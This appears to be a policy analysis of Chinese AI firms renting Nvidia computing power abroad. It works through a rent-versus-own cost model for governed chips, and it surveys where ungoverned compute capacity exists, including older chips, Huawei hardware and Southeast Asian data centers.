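On November 12, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were rushing to reserve computing capacity overseas because they feared that the controversy around Nvidia's departing chief executive, Jensen Huang, would speed up US legislation against remote access. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026), which summarizes the report, says that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving overseas capacity, other companies had approached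 data center operators, and smaller laboratories were considering doing the same. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relies on three unnamed people and does not establish who, if anyone, signed a contract or for how many chips. Tencent told Reuters that its leasing complies with the law.

Much of this record comes from unnamed sources speaking to a handful of newspapers, and individual figures could be wrong. The general pattern is much more reliable, because Bloomberg had documents for Alibaba's arrangement and competing outlets name the same few companies. Technical evidence is less useful for distinguishing rental from other routes. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, but a smuggled chip would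 presumably leave the same traces as a rented one.

### How much computing power Chinese firms rent

Nobody outside the cloud providers knows how much computing Chinese firms rent in total. ChinaTalk's April 2026 newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that all four major US cloud companies declined to say what share of their computing serves Chinese firms. Researchers have therefore estimated the amount from press reports, tender documents and company accounts. They express their estimates in H100 equivalents, which ChinaTalk calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed at low-precision arithmetic by that of an H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.5.

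ChinaTalk estimated a median of 1,026,000 H100 equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which started from a list of known and suspected clusters, each with a range of possible sizes, and a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. The simulation drew a random value from every range, added them up, and repeated this many times to get a spread of totals. The biggest unknown was a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor. The simulation shows how uncertain the inputs are but can't correct them, so an error in the multiplier would make the total wrong too.

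*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates a lower and an upper bound instead. The lower bound, 670,000 H100 equivalents, is the sum of rentals that journalists and others have reported. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what the leading US laboratories use leaves 11 million, and further deductions leave about 9 million that anyone, Chinese or not, could rent. King thinks the truth is probably near the lower bound. That bound is close to ChinaTalk's median, but the agreement is only weak confirmation because both relied on the same kind of public reporting.

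According to Huxiu, the figure of one million, with three quarters of it in Southeast Asia, is a projection for the end of 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives a fuller version, in which China has one million H100 equivalents through foreign clouds in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, while its total from all sources grows from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. Huxiu doesn't explain how the institute reached the three-quarters share, so that share deserves less trust than the total. If ChinaTalk was right that Chinese firms could already access a million in April, the institute's figure for December implies almost no growth in a booming market. One of the two is probably off, though both fit within ChinaTalk's wide range.

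Chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of all the AI computing available to Chinese firms by the Institute for Progress's figures, and a little over a third by ChinaTalk's figures, which give a total of only 2.8 million.

ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of delays in communicating with distant data centers. This seems inconsistent with the reports about Alibaba and ByteDance. Training needs very fast links between the chips in a cluster, but the engineers who supervise it can be thousands of kilometers away. A reader replying to the article raised a similar objection and suggested that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad were the more likely obstacle.

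Johor's data centers have grown enough to make a Southeast Asian share of that size physically possible. Huxiu reports that the computing equipment operating there drew 10 megawatts in 2021 and more than 900 by the end of 2025. Caijing cites Structure Research, a research firm, for contracted capacity, which rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to over 2,300. A server with eight B200s draws about 14 kilowatts at full load and provides 20 H100 equivalents, so 750,000 H100 equivalents would need roughly 525 megawatts, or over 900 with H100 servers. Chinese tenants would have to occupy a large part of Johor's data center space, or a good deal of space elsewhere in the region.

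Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, reports that American as well as Chinese technology giants are behind the investment in South-east Asia. Huxiu reports that two operators, DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, account for at least 58% of Johor's working capacity, and that ByteDance is the largest customer of the Chinese-backed operators.

*US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) reports a New York Times finding, based on investment filings, trade records and industry data, that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers built at least 29 of 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. That is about a third of the sites, but some with a Chinese shareholder may have no Chinese tenants, and those with a Chinese tenant may have many others as well. The count also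 doesn't measure how many AI chips each site holds. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) says that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market. This can be consistent with the Times count because US companies run many of the large sites for their own use.

### What Chinese firms did when they could buy

These tenants could not legally buy the chips they rented, so the rentals are little evidence that they preferred renting to buying. Whether they bought the chips that US law allowed is better evidence of their preferences, because since October 2022 they could usually have rented something stronger abroad.

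| Period | Chips on lawful sale to China | Estimated purchases | In H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,500 | 155,000 |
| After October 2023, until April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| December 2025 to November 2026 | H200 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The first three rows are from ChinaTalk, which relies on data from the research group Epoch AI, and the last row uses an estimate by Grunewald. The figures leave out smaller purchases from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

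Until April 2025, Chinese firms bought nearly everything Nvidia was allowed to design for them. They bought almost 1.5 million H20s, although the H20 has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed and they could have rented H100s in Singapore. Part of the explanation is the H20's high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk considers the chip arguably stronger than an H100 at inference. A company that serves millions of Chinese users a day also has good reason to keep the machines that serve them in China. So firms with a choice owned the chips that served their users and rented mainly for training, where the gap in quality between the chips they could buy and those they could rent was largest.

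Smuggling also suggests that renting has not fully replaced buying. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents entered China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. ChinaTalk puts the figure at about 452,000. Smugglers took serious legal risks to bring in these chips while renting comparable ones was lawful. Some buyers may have been blacklisted, distrusted foreign providers, or found no capacity to rent. Buyers who care most about secrecy may also prefer smuggled chips on their own premises to lawful rentals, because a rental provider can measure their usage.

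The rentals were often as close to ownership as the law permitted. Tan describes contracts of five to seven years, which cover most of a chip's useful life. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and Grunewald remarks that it looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. Companies that wanted flexibility, or wanted to limit their involvement with the hardware, would not usually make commitments like these.

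### Beijing's fears about the H20 and the H200

The episodes nearest to a real test began in the summer of 2025, when US law allowed Chinese firms to buy a chip that they were told might contain a hidden control. In July the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20. On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible "backdoors" in the chip, and cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government-related work.

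The Financial Times' sources dated the rise in offshore training from April, when firms could not get H20s at all. If fear of hidden controls had driven firms abroad, the rise should have come after July. The sources' accounts are not precise enough to rule out a further jump in August. Firms also went abroad for Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, which shipped in large numbers throughout 2025 and which they could not lawfully train on at home, whatever they thought of the H20.

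The US government began to allow sales of the H200 in December 2025. The Institute for Progress calculated that the chip would be almost six times as powerful as the H20. According to ServerNews, exporters must show that the sales do not come at the expense of American buyers, and customers must adopt compliance procedures and let independent laboratories in the United States test the chips. The government also takes 25% of the revenue, according to The Straits Times. King reports a cap of 75,000 chips per customer and notes that no cap applied to rental, even of more advanced chips.

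Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November 2026. A single customer could have bought nearly twice that many under the reported cap, so the cap cannot explain the shortfall. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, more than three times Grunewald's estimate for H200s in China. The Straits Times blames both governments, saying that US conditions complicated the approvals and that Beijing was reportedly hesitant. Tang and Tran had predicted in February that Beijing could use selective approval of imports as leverage. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described H200 shipments as "highly uncertain" despite reports that China might relax its own restrictions.

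Chinese firms have both bought domestic chips and continued to rent computing power abroad. TrendForce expects domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026, and ChinaTalk had already counted about 900,000 H100 equivalents of them in the spring. Abroad, Moonshot has leased computing power in Indonesia, and Tencent has negotiated with Oracle. DeepSeek, by contrast, kept its main training in China, with Huawei engineers based at its headquarters, and delayed a model when the Huawei chips proved unstable and slow to communicate with one another. The Information reported that DeepSeek had also used thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips, a claim Nvidia called far-fetched.

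Several things explain the renting at least as well as any dislike of a hidden control:

- Tenants abroad got better chips. A B200 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H200.
- Rental avoided the cap, the testing and the wait for a US license.
- Beijing was discouraging imports, so many firms faced a second restriction from their own government and were not really free to buy.
- Domestic chips were in short supply at the top end. Experts told Caijing that China had plenty of low- and mid-range computing power but not enough for training very large models.

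Renting also wouldn't protect a company that feared Nvidia could switch off its chips remotely, because an H100 or B200 in Malaysia comes from the same manufacturer as an H20 in Shanghai. The company renting out the chips could also cut off access. The natural response to that fear is to buy from Huawei, as Beijing told companies to do. Renting does, however, get around a location tracker. The Chinese regulator raised both concerns at once, so their effects can't be separated in this episode.

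### What carries over to a company that is free to buy

The Chinese cases show that companies can do large training runs on chips rented on another continent. Providers in several countries accepted customers whom the US government was trying to hold back, and some tenants hid behind shell companies. The market could also supply clusters of thousands of chips within a year or two of the demand appearing. In Johor, it was helped by cheap land, electricity at about half Singapore's price and operators who could build a data hall in nine to twelve months. A company in Munich that would rather not own a governed chip should find renting abroad easier, because no government wants to stop it.

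Chinese firms rented abroad because of the ban, and when the law gave them a choice, they mostly bought. If a ban on the best chips moved only a fifth to a third of China's AI computing abroad, a meter on chips that stay on sale would presumably move less. The comparison is loose, because Chinese firms could fall back on a subsidized domestic industry, and many could have rented more if more had been available. A German company has no domestic equivalent of Huawei, and if every chip on sale in Europe carried a meter, its main alternative might be a foreign data center with older chips.

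The H20 and H200 also differ from the proposed governed chips. Nobody has shown that either contained a control, and the conditions on the H200 were legal ones that officials enforced on paper. A buyer who objects to a meter is objecting to a real control that operates for as long as the chip runs. But Chinese buyers had far more to fear from an American control than a German company would, because the US government was openly trying to slow them down. They still bought 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. US lawmakers first introduced the Chip Security Act a month later, so those purchases show how strongly firms preferred to own their chips, but not how much a tracking requirement would weaken that preference.

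## What renting costs compared with owning

Even a company that dislikes governed chips has to ask what avoiding them would cost. Renting abroad is the better choice for it when

*R* + *M* + *L* < *O* + *A*

where the terms, all in dollars over the same period, are:

- *R*, the rent.
- *M*, the cost of moving the work abroad, such as copying data, adapting software to unfamiliar machines and paying lawyers.
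- *L*, the expected loss from a cut-off, which is the chance that the company loses access early multiplied by what that would cost it.
- *O*, the cost of owning: the purchase price, hosting, electricity and upkeep, minus what the chips fetch at the end.
- *A*, the company's aversion to the governance feature, meaning the most it would pay to avoid it. If an authority could refuse to renew the chip's license, the company's fear of that belongs here too.

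The aversion *A* has no list price, but renting and buying break even when it equals *R* + *M* + *L* − *O*. A company should rent abroad if its aversion is above this figure and buy if it is below. If the figure is negative, renting is cheaper even for a company that doesn't mind the feature at all.

For Chinese companies that wanted the best chips at home, *O* was a black-market price. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server in late November 2026, five to six times the US price. At $3.4 million per eight-chip server, 1,000 chips would cost $425 million, while renting them abroad for three years would cost roughly $120 million. These companies had reason to rent regardless of what they thought of built-in controls, so their rentals are not evidence about *A*. However, the $3.4 million is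 an asking price, and sales may be rare. Wallstreetcn's *倒卖B300*, an article from the magazine Caijing, follows a middleman who spent two months trying to broker B300 servers in Shenzhen without closing a deal.

### A worked example: 1,000 chips for three years

Suppose the company in Munich wants 1,000 B300s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful chips, for three years from December 2026, and expects to keep them busy 70% of the time. It needs 125 servers. Wallstreetcn gives a US factory price of about $550,000 per server in October 2026. The markup Ferreira reports implies a price between $570,000 and $680,000.

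The company also needs somewhere to house the chips. CBRE, a large property firm, forecasts in its *Midyear Outlook* that average US rents in 2026 will exceed $215 per kilowatt per month for customers who need 250 to 500 kilowatts. If each chip, with its share of the server and network, takes 2 kilowatts, the company's 1,000 chips need 2,000 kilowatts. Landlords negotiate separate prices for sites that large, so the CBRE rent gives only a rough estimate of the hosting cost.

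Resale value is the least certain figure, because no B300 is three years old yet. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that lenders to the neocloud CoreWeave write chips down in equal steps over six years, which would leave half the price after three. This is an accounting rule, so a buyer may pay a different price. Operators rarely dismantle or move a rack once they have installed it, and loan agreements at three neoclouds forbid those companies to sell the servers in the ordinary course of business, so there may be few second-hand sales to check the estimate against.

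| Cost of owning for three years | Basis | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 125 servers | $550,000 each, October 2026 | 68.8 |
| Network and storage | Assumed: 15% of the server price, no resale value | 10.3 |
| Hosting | $215 per kilowatt per month, 2026 | 15.5 |
| Electricity | Assumed: 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, average draw of 2,000 kilowatts including cooling | 5.3 |
| Staff and repairs | Assumed: $2 million a year | 6.0 |
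| Interest | Assumed: 8% a year on the average sum tied up | 13.6 |
| Resale of servers | Half the purchase price | −34.4 |
| **Total** | | **85.1** |

*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collected contract prices that data center builders had disclosed by October 2026. IREN, another neocloud, had recently signed three-year contracts at over $20 million per megawatt per year. At $20 million, the company would pay $120 million to rent 2 megawatts for three years, or about $4.57 per chip-hour.

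The estimates of $1 million for moving and a 10% chance of being cut off are guesses. A company that lost its access might have to rent for six months at short-term prices, which are about twice as high, and pay an extra $20 million, so the expected loss is $2 million. The break-even aversion is then 120 + 1 + 2 − 85, or about $38 million.

The company would therefore have to dislike the feature enough to pay about 45% on top of the cost of owning, or $1.45 for every hour that each chip is installed. Avoiding a location check is unlikely to be worth that much to a company with a lawful data center, because the authorities would learn little more than an address from it. Avoiding a meter or a revocable license might be, if the company thought that it would lose a lead over its competitors by revealing a training run, or that losing the license would stop its business.

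The 70% utilization hardly affects this comparison. Most of an owner's costs are fixed, and the tenant is in much the same position. Clifford Chance's *Data centres and AI compute infrastructure insights 2026* (2026) describes growing use of "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer pays for its chips whether it uses them or not. Idle time therefore raises the cost of each useful hour for both, to $4.62 for the owner and $6.52 for the tenant.

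Other assumptions matter more. If the servers were worthless after three years, the break-even figure would fall from $38 million to about $8 million. A start-up that has to pay 20% a year for capital would break even at about $18 million. With electricity at 20 cents, which is more realistic for Germany, the figure would be $33 million. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that memory prices would push up the cost of servers from early 2027. Waiting until then would lower the figure to about $31 million if servers cost 15% more and rents stayed the same.

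A longer contract can eliminate the extra cost of renting. On the same assumptions, owning the chips for five years would cost about $130 million. The five-year contracts that Cape Fear Advisors examined range from $9.7 million per megawatt per year, which Microsoft pays IREN, to $18.7 million in IREN's contract with Nvidia. For 2 megawatts over five years, that is between $97 million and $187 million. A tenant with Microsoft's bargaining power could pay less than an owner, but a German company renting 1,000 chips would probably not get Microsoft's price.

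Most of these prices come from American companies, and rents in a permissive jurisdiction could be quite different, or even lower. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, citing an earlier Financial Times report, says that Chinese data centers charged $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s when the same server cost about $10 an hour in the United States.

### Short jobs and idle chips

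Renting looks much better for a single three-month training run. Short contracts cost more per hour, but an owner would have to find a use or a buyer for the machines afterwards. Cape Fear Advisors puts CoreWeave's three- to six-month contracts at about $40 million per megawatt per year, which comes to $20 million for this run, or $9.13 per chip-hour.

Published hourly prices fall both above and below that. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) cites an index that put the B300 at $7.19 per hour on November 24, down from $7.72 at the end of October. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 four days later. Depending on the index, the run would cost between $16 million and $24 million. Such figures may differ partly because they mix advertised prices with prices paid. EconoTimes' *H100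 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October providers advertised the older H100 at a median of $3.53, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74.

If the company bought the servers for the run and resold them three months later for 70% of their price, owning would cost about $34 million. To match the rent, it would have to resell them for about 90%. That would be hard at the moment because sellers have offered thousands of B300s since the remote-access rule took effect, as Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*.

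Low utilization also favors renting, but only if the tenant can pay by the hour. Suppose the company needs its 1,000 chips 20% of the time over three years. At the short-term price, it would pay $48 million for the hours it used. An owner using its chips that little would save perhaps half the electricity, compared with running them full time, and almost nothing else.

| $ million | Three years, 70% use | Three-month run | Three years, 20% use |
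|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 120.0 | 20.0 | 48.0 |
| Moving | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected loss from a cut-off | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Cost of owning | 85.1 | 34.4 | 82.4 |
| **Break-even aversion** | **37.9** | **−13.2** | **−31.4** |

Renting by the hour is cheaper than owning if the company uses the chips less than about a third of the time. The threshold is 42% with the lower of the two B300 indexes and 28% with the higher one.

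In the second and third columns, renting costs less than owning even if the company has no aversion to governed chips. A company in that position would probably rent even if nobody had ever proposed a governed chip, so it would be a mistake to count it as a case of regulatory flight. The governance feature could still affect where the company rents.

These results depend on a large discount for long commitments, which has not always existed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that long contracts weren't necessarily cheaper than on-demand rental, because some companies were desperate enough to pay extra for guaranteed access. Since then, short-term prices have risen faster than long-term ones. The spot rent for a B200 rose 28% between May and November 2026, while the price of a 24-month contract rose 14%, according to Silicon Data figures cited in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

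### What the price leaves out

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists the drawbacks Chinese developers face when they rent abroad: small allocations, delays caused by distance, little freedom to customize the system and sometimes a queue. People who had rented Nvidia's Blackwell chips told The Wall Street Journal that it was expensive and awkward. A German customer would face most of the same problems, except those caused by US restrictions on Chinese customers.

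Moving data is mainly a problem for training, and only for some kinds of model. The 80 terabytes that Chinese engineers carried to Malaysia in suitcases would cost only $8,000 to send, even at 10 cents per gigabyte. But a company training on video might have 10 petabytes, which would cost $1 million to send at the same price and take three months at 10 gigabits a second. Serving users involves far less data at a time, but more of it is personal, and European law restricts sending personal data to countries without comparable protection.

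Distance matters little for training, as the Chinese runs abroad showed, but users would notice it. Malaysia is about 10,000 kilometers from Munich, so a message and its reply take at least a tenth of a second, and usually longer because cables don't run straight. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can tolerate that delay. It is a bigger problem for voice calls and for AI agents that work on a computer in Munich and have to query the model hundreds of times in sequence. At 0.15 seconds each, 200 exchanges add half a minute.

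A big training run also needs all its chips at once, in one place, on a fast network. In a tight market, a tenant may wait months for such a cluster. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in April 2026, compared trying to rent one to buying drugs. A company serving users can add chips a few servers at a time from several providers, but it cannot postpone its busiest hours.

By late November the queue had shortened, at least for customers outside China. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, reports that Asian operators were trying to rent spare capacity to American customers, and they would presumably rent it to German customers too.

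The provider decides how to lay out the network, storage and cooling, and which low-level software to run. A standard arrangement is usually good enough for serving a finished model, but small differences in how fast the chips communicate can slow a whole training run. The largest developers tune all of these things themselves. A tenant with a contract for a whole building can ask for changes, while one with 125 servers will mostly take what the provider offers.

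Renting also means trusting the operator. A chip needs a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, in readable form while it runs, so someone with physical access to the machine may be able to copy them. Training also exposes the renting company's code and data, although the weights are not worth much until late in the run. When the model is serving users, the finished weights stay on every server running it for as long as the service lasts.

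Recent Nvidia chips can encrypt their memory and give a tenant proof that this protection is on. The proof depends on a secret key inside the chip and on Nvidia vouching for it. A tenant that went abroad because it distrusted controls built into chips would therefore be relying on another built-in mechanism to keep the provider out of its data. The provider would also learn how much computing the tenant used, which is most of what a regulator would have learned from a meter. A company that mainly wants secrecy should therefore reduce *A* to reflect its worries about the provider before comparing it with the break-even figure, and little of *A* may remain.

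Several parties can end a rental. Oracle dropped Tencent's lease under US pressure, the remote-access rule set a 90-day license deadline, and Nvidia limits providers' Chinese revenue. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, concludes that it is getting harder for Chinese companies to use either lawful route to Nvidia's chips, renting abroad or buying the weaker cards that comply with US rules.

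None of these measures targets a company in Munich, so it is less likely to be cut off, but measures against others could still harm it. According to Stan, Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which would also delay new machines for a German tenant there. A provider that loses its Chinese customers might also go bankrupt.

A cut-off does more immediate harm to a company that serves users than to one training a model, because a service stops at once unless the company has capacity elsewhere. A training program saves its progress at intervals, and a tenant that regularly copies those files home loses only the work done since the last copy. It must then find another cluster, which could take longer than repeating the lost work. With 90 days' notice, a company would have just enough time to finish a three-month run.

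### For whom renting is a close substitute

Customers that already rent, including most start-ups and universities, lose the least by going abroad. They already pay rent and let a provider see their usage, so moving from a data center in Frankfurt to one in Malaysia adds only the moving cost and the extra risk of being cut off. In the example, that comes to $3 million over three years, less than a tenth of the added cost for a would-be owner, and a slightly lower rent abroad could offset it. A location check gives these tenants no reason to leave, but a meter or a license that required tenant checks might.

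Start-ups have further reasons to rent. Few can raise $79 million for servers and a network before they have revenue, and many don't know how many chips they will need in a year. Renting also suits short projects and irregular workloads, for the reasons in the second and third columns of the table. The main obstacle for these customers is finding a provider abroad with a suitable cluster free when they need it.

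A large developer with constant demand has the most to gain from owning. The break-even aversion grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips, so at 100,000 chips it would approach $4 billion over three years. Such a developer could bargain for a cheap five-year lease, and even the biggest companies rent. Cape Fear Advisors lists deals in which Anthropic and Google take capacity from SpaceX that may end on 90 days' notice. But those deals are between American companies, and each customer has other sources of computing power. If a developer put most of its chips in one permissive jurisdiction, its whole business would depend on a provider and a government that it can't easily influence.

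Chinese developers accepted their dependence on rented computing power because they had little choice. ForkLog's *Media* reports that iFlytek employees told the Financial Times that renting was expensive but viable, and that long-term use was effectively the same as ownership.

Renting in a permissive jurisdiction is hardly an option for militaries and intelligence agencies at any price, because a foreign operator would have physical access to machines running secret work. A government that wanted to keep its own chips free of a governance feature would more likely exempt itself from the mandate. Physical access is also a problem, though a less extreme one, for hospitals, banks and drug companies with confidential data. Some could rent abroad for work on public data and do the rest on governed chips at home.

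## Where ungoverned capacity could be found and who would use it

A company that would pay to avoid a governance feature still needs suitable chips to rent, in a country whose authorities won't ask who it is. Some could be older chips sold before the feature became compulsory, and some could come from manufacturers not subject to the requirement, above all Huawei. The rest would be governed chips whose feature can't identify the renter. These would suit a company that only wants to keep its name from the authorities, but not one that objects to being metered.

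### Older chips

On the day a requirement takes effect, nearly all installed chips lack the feature, but their share of computing power falls as new chips are added. If total installed computing power multiplies by *g* each year and no older chips are retired, their share after *t* years is 1/*g*ᵗ.

Estimates of *g* have fallen. In January 2026, Epoch AI put average growth since 2022 at about 3.3 times a year. Its latest figure, in *Data Insights* of November 18, is 2.6 times in a year. Sales growth has also slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. If sales grow at a steady rate, the installed total eventually grows at that rate too.

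| Growth per year | Share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times (an older estimate, for Nvidia chips only) | 43% | 8.2% | 1.6% |
| 2.6 times (November 2026) | 38% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| 3 times (about the rate in 2025) | 33% | 3.7% | 0.4% |

At the latest growth rate, the chips in place today will make up only about 6% of the world's AI computing power in December 2029, but that is still a large amount of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, so there are probably around 40 million now.

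Most AI chips belong to owners who would not suit a company avoiding oversight. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% for everywhere else. If the five companies own the same proportion abroad as they do worldwide, other owners outside the United States and China hold about 5% of the total, or 2 million H100 equivalents. Many of those chips will be in countries that are hardly permissive, such as Japan and Germany.

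By the end of 2029 those 2 million would be only 0.3% of the world total, but they would be enough for 20 clusters of 100,000 H100s. At the speed and utilization that Sastry and colleagues assume, one such cluster could perform 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, more than ten times their estimate for GPT-4. The same chips will train better models each year as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list this algorithmic progress as one of the core difficulties in enforcing a limit on training.

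Old chips wear out and cost more to run, but probably not enough to take them off the market. By Epoch AI's figures, an A100 from 2022 draws 400 watts and does about a third of an H100's work, so it needs about 1.8 times as much electricity for the same computation. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about 11 cents an hour per H100 equivalent, including cooling and other overheads. Customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in October. The added expense would matter little to a tenant who wanted chips without a meter, although the tenant would need three times as many chips and a network to connect them.

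The date of the requirement matters more than chip retirements do. Each year of delay adds another year's production to the ungoverned stock, multiplying it by 2.6 at current growth. The latest date the March text of the Chip Security Act would allow for a rule on stronger features is late 2030. If the rule came then and growth hadn't slowed, the stock without those features would be about 46 times today's, and today's chips would be a small part of it.

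Regulators could also bring some older chips under control after the sale. Scher and Thiergart describe adding a secondary processor next to an existing chip, and think developers could design and test one version in under two years. Location checks need even less work, since Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already authenticate Blackwell chips, and the Blackwell B300 accounts for most of the computing power Nvidia now sells. But someone has to install the software or the processor, and a provider whose customers came to avoid such controls would do so only under pressure.

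### Huawei chips outside China

A US requirement would cover Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, leaving Chinese manufacturers as the main alternative, but they have exported very little so far. In August 2026 Huawei bid to build AI data centers for the Egyptian government with 2,008 of its Ascend chips. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that this would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips, after more than a year of attempts. The order was equivalent to only a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips, but the US government took it seriously enough to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. The American side appears to have won, according to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026).

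Malaysia may become the first buyer. In September, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the government was leaning towards Huawei's 910C for a $494 million national AI project but had signed nothing. At the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, the whole budget would buy just under 25,000 chips, or about 19,000 H100 equivalents. The real number would be lower because servers and buildings also cost money. The project is also meant to give Malaysia more control over its own data (*Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026), so little of its capacity may ever be available for foreigners to rent.

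US pressure has held back buyers as well. In 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate US export controls. It later removed those words during a dispute with Beijing, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Even so, a data center operator that also wants Nvidia chips has reason to be careful about using Ascend.

Huawei's larger constraint is production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which US restrictions make hard for Chinese firms to obtain. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's, and Chinese AI developers would want most of that.

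A foreign customer can now rent Huawei chips inside China. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) describes a $150 million cluster for overseas customers that opened in a southern Chinese city in November. A company in Munich could use it to avoid American metering, but its work would run on machines under Chinese jurisdiction. Garcia Herrero estimates that the 950DT performs 55 to 75% below an H100. The cluster might suit a company with a modest model and few secrets, but it is a poor choice for one that went abroad to protect a lead over competitors.

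### Governed chips with unknown tenants

For a tenant who only wants to avoid being identified, governed chips abroad would be the largest supply, and that supply would grow with the market instead of shrinking. Even the chips' owner may be hard to identify. Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose chips Alibaba used, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, reportedly more than anyone else in Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), a US research group that traces illicit trade, found that the company had a web of beneficial owners who may have ties to China. A location check would confirm that Megaspeed's chips were in Malaysia without revealing who owned the company.

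Some features could limit a tenant without identifying it. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about restricting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry a chatbot's answers but not the constant exchange of data that training across many groups requires. The limit would apply equally to tenants and owners in any country. But honest tenants couldn't train large models on those chips either, and inspectors would need physical access to check that nobody had added a faster link.

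### What a host country needs besides weak rules

Many countries have no rules on who may rent a chip, but few of them could host a large cluster. The chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says a data center typically needs about twice its chips' rated power, so the host has to supply about 140 megawatts around the clock. International network links are less of an obstacle for training, but a company serving users needs several independent routes.

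Finance is harder to get. In the United States, companies built 48% of live data center capacity for their own use. In Southeast Asia the figure is 16%, and most of the rest belongs to landlords who build with bank loans and lease out the space. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion of syndicated loans, which several banks share, for the region's data centers since 2023. Southeast Asian banks provided 31%, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Lenders want tenants who will still be paying in five years, so a landlord whose customers were small and secretive would struggle to borrow. ByteDance didn't have that problem, because 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion towards one of its loans, but companies avoiding a meter would have no government or national banking system behind them.

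The host also needs American chips, which gives Washington some leverage over the host's rules for tenants. Without new shipments, its data centers would depend on older chips and whatever Huawei could spare.

### Malaysia, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates

Three countries that have attracted large data centers show how much the law can vary. The rules below were in force or had been announced by 2025.

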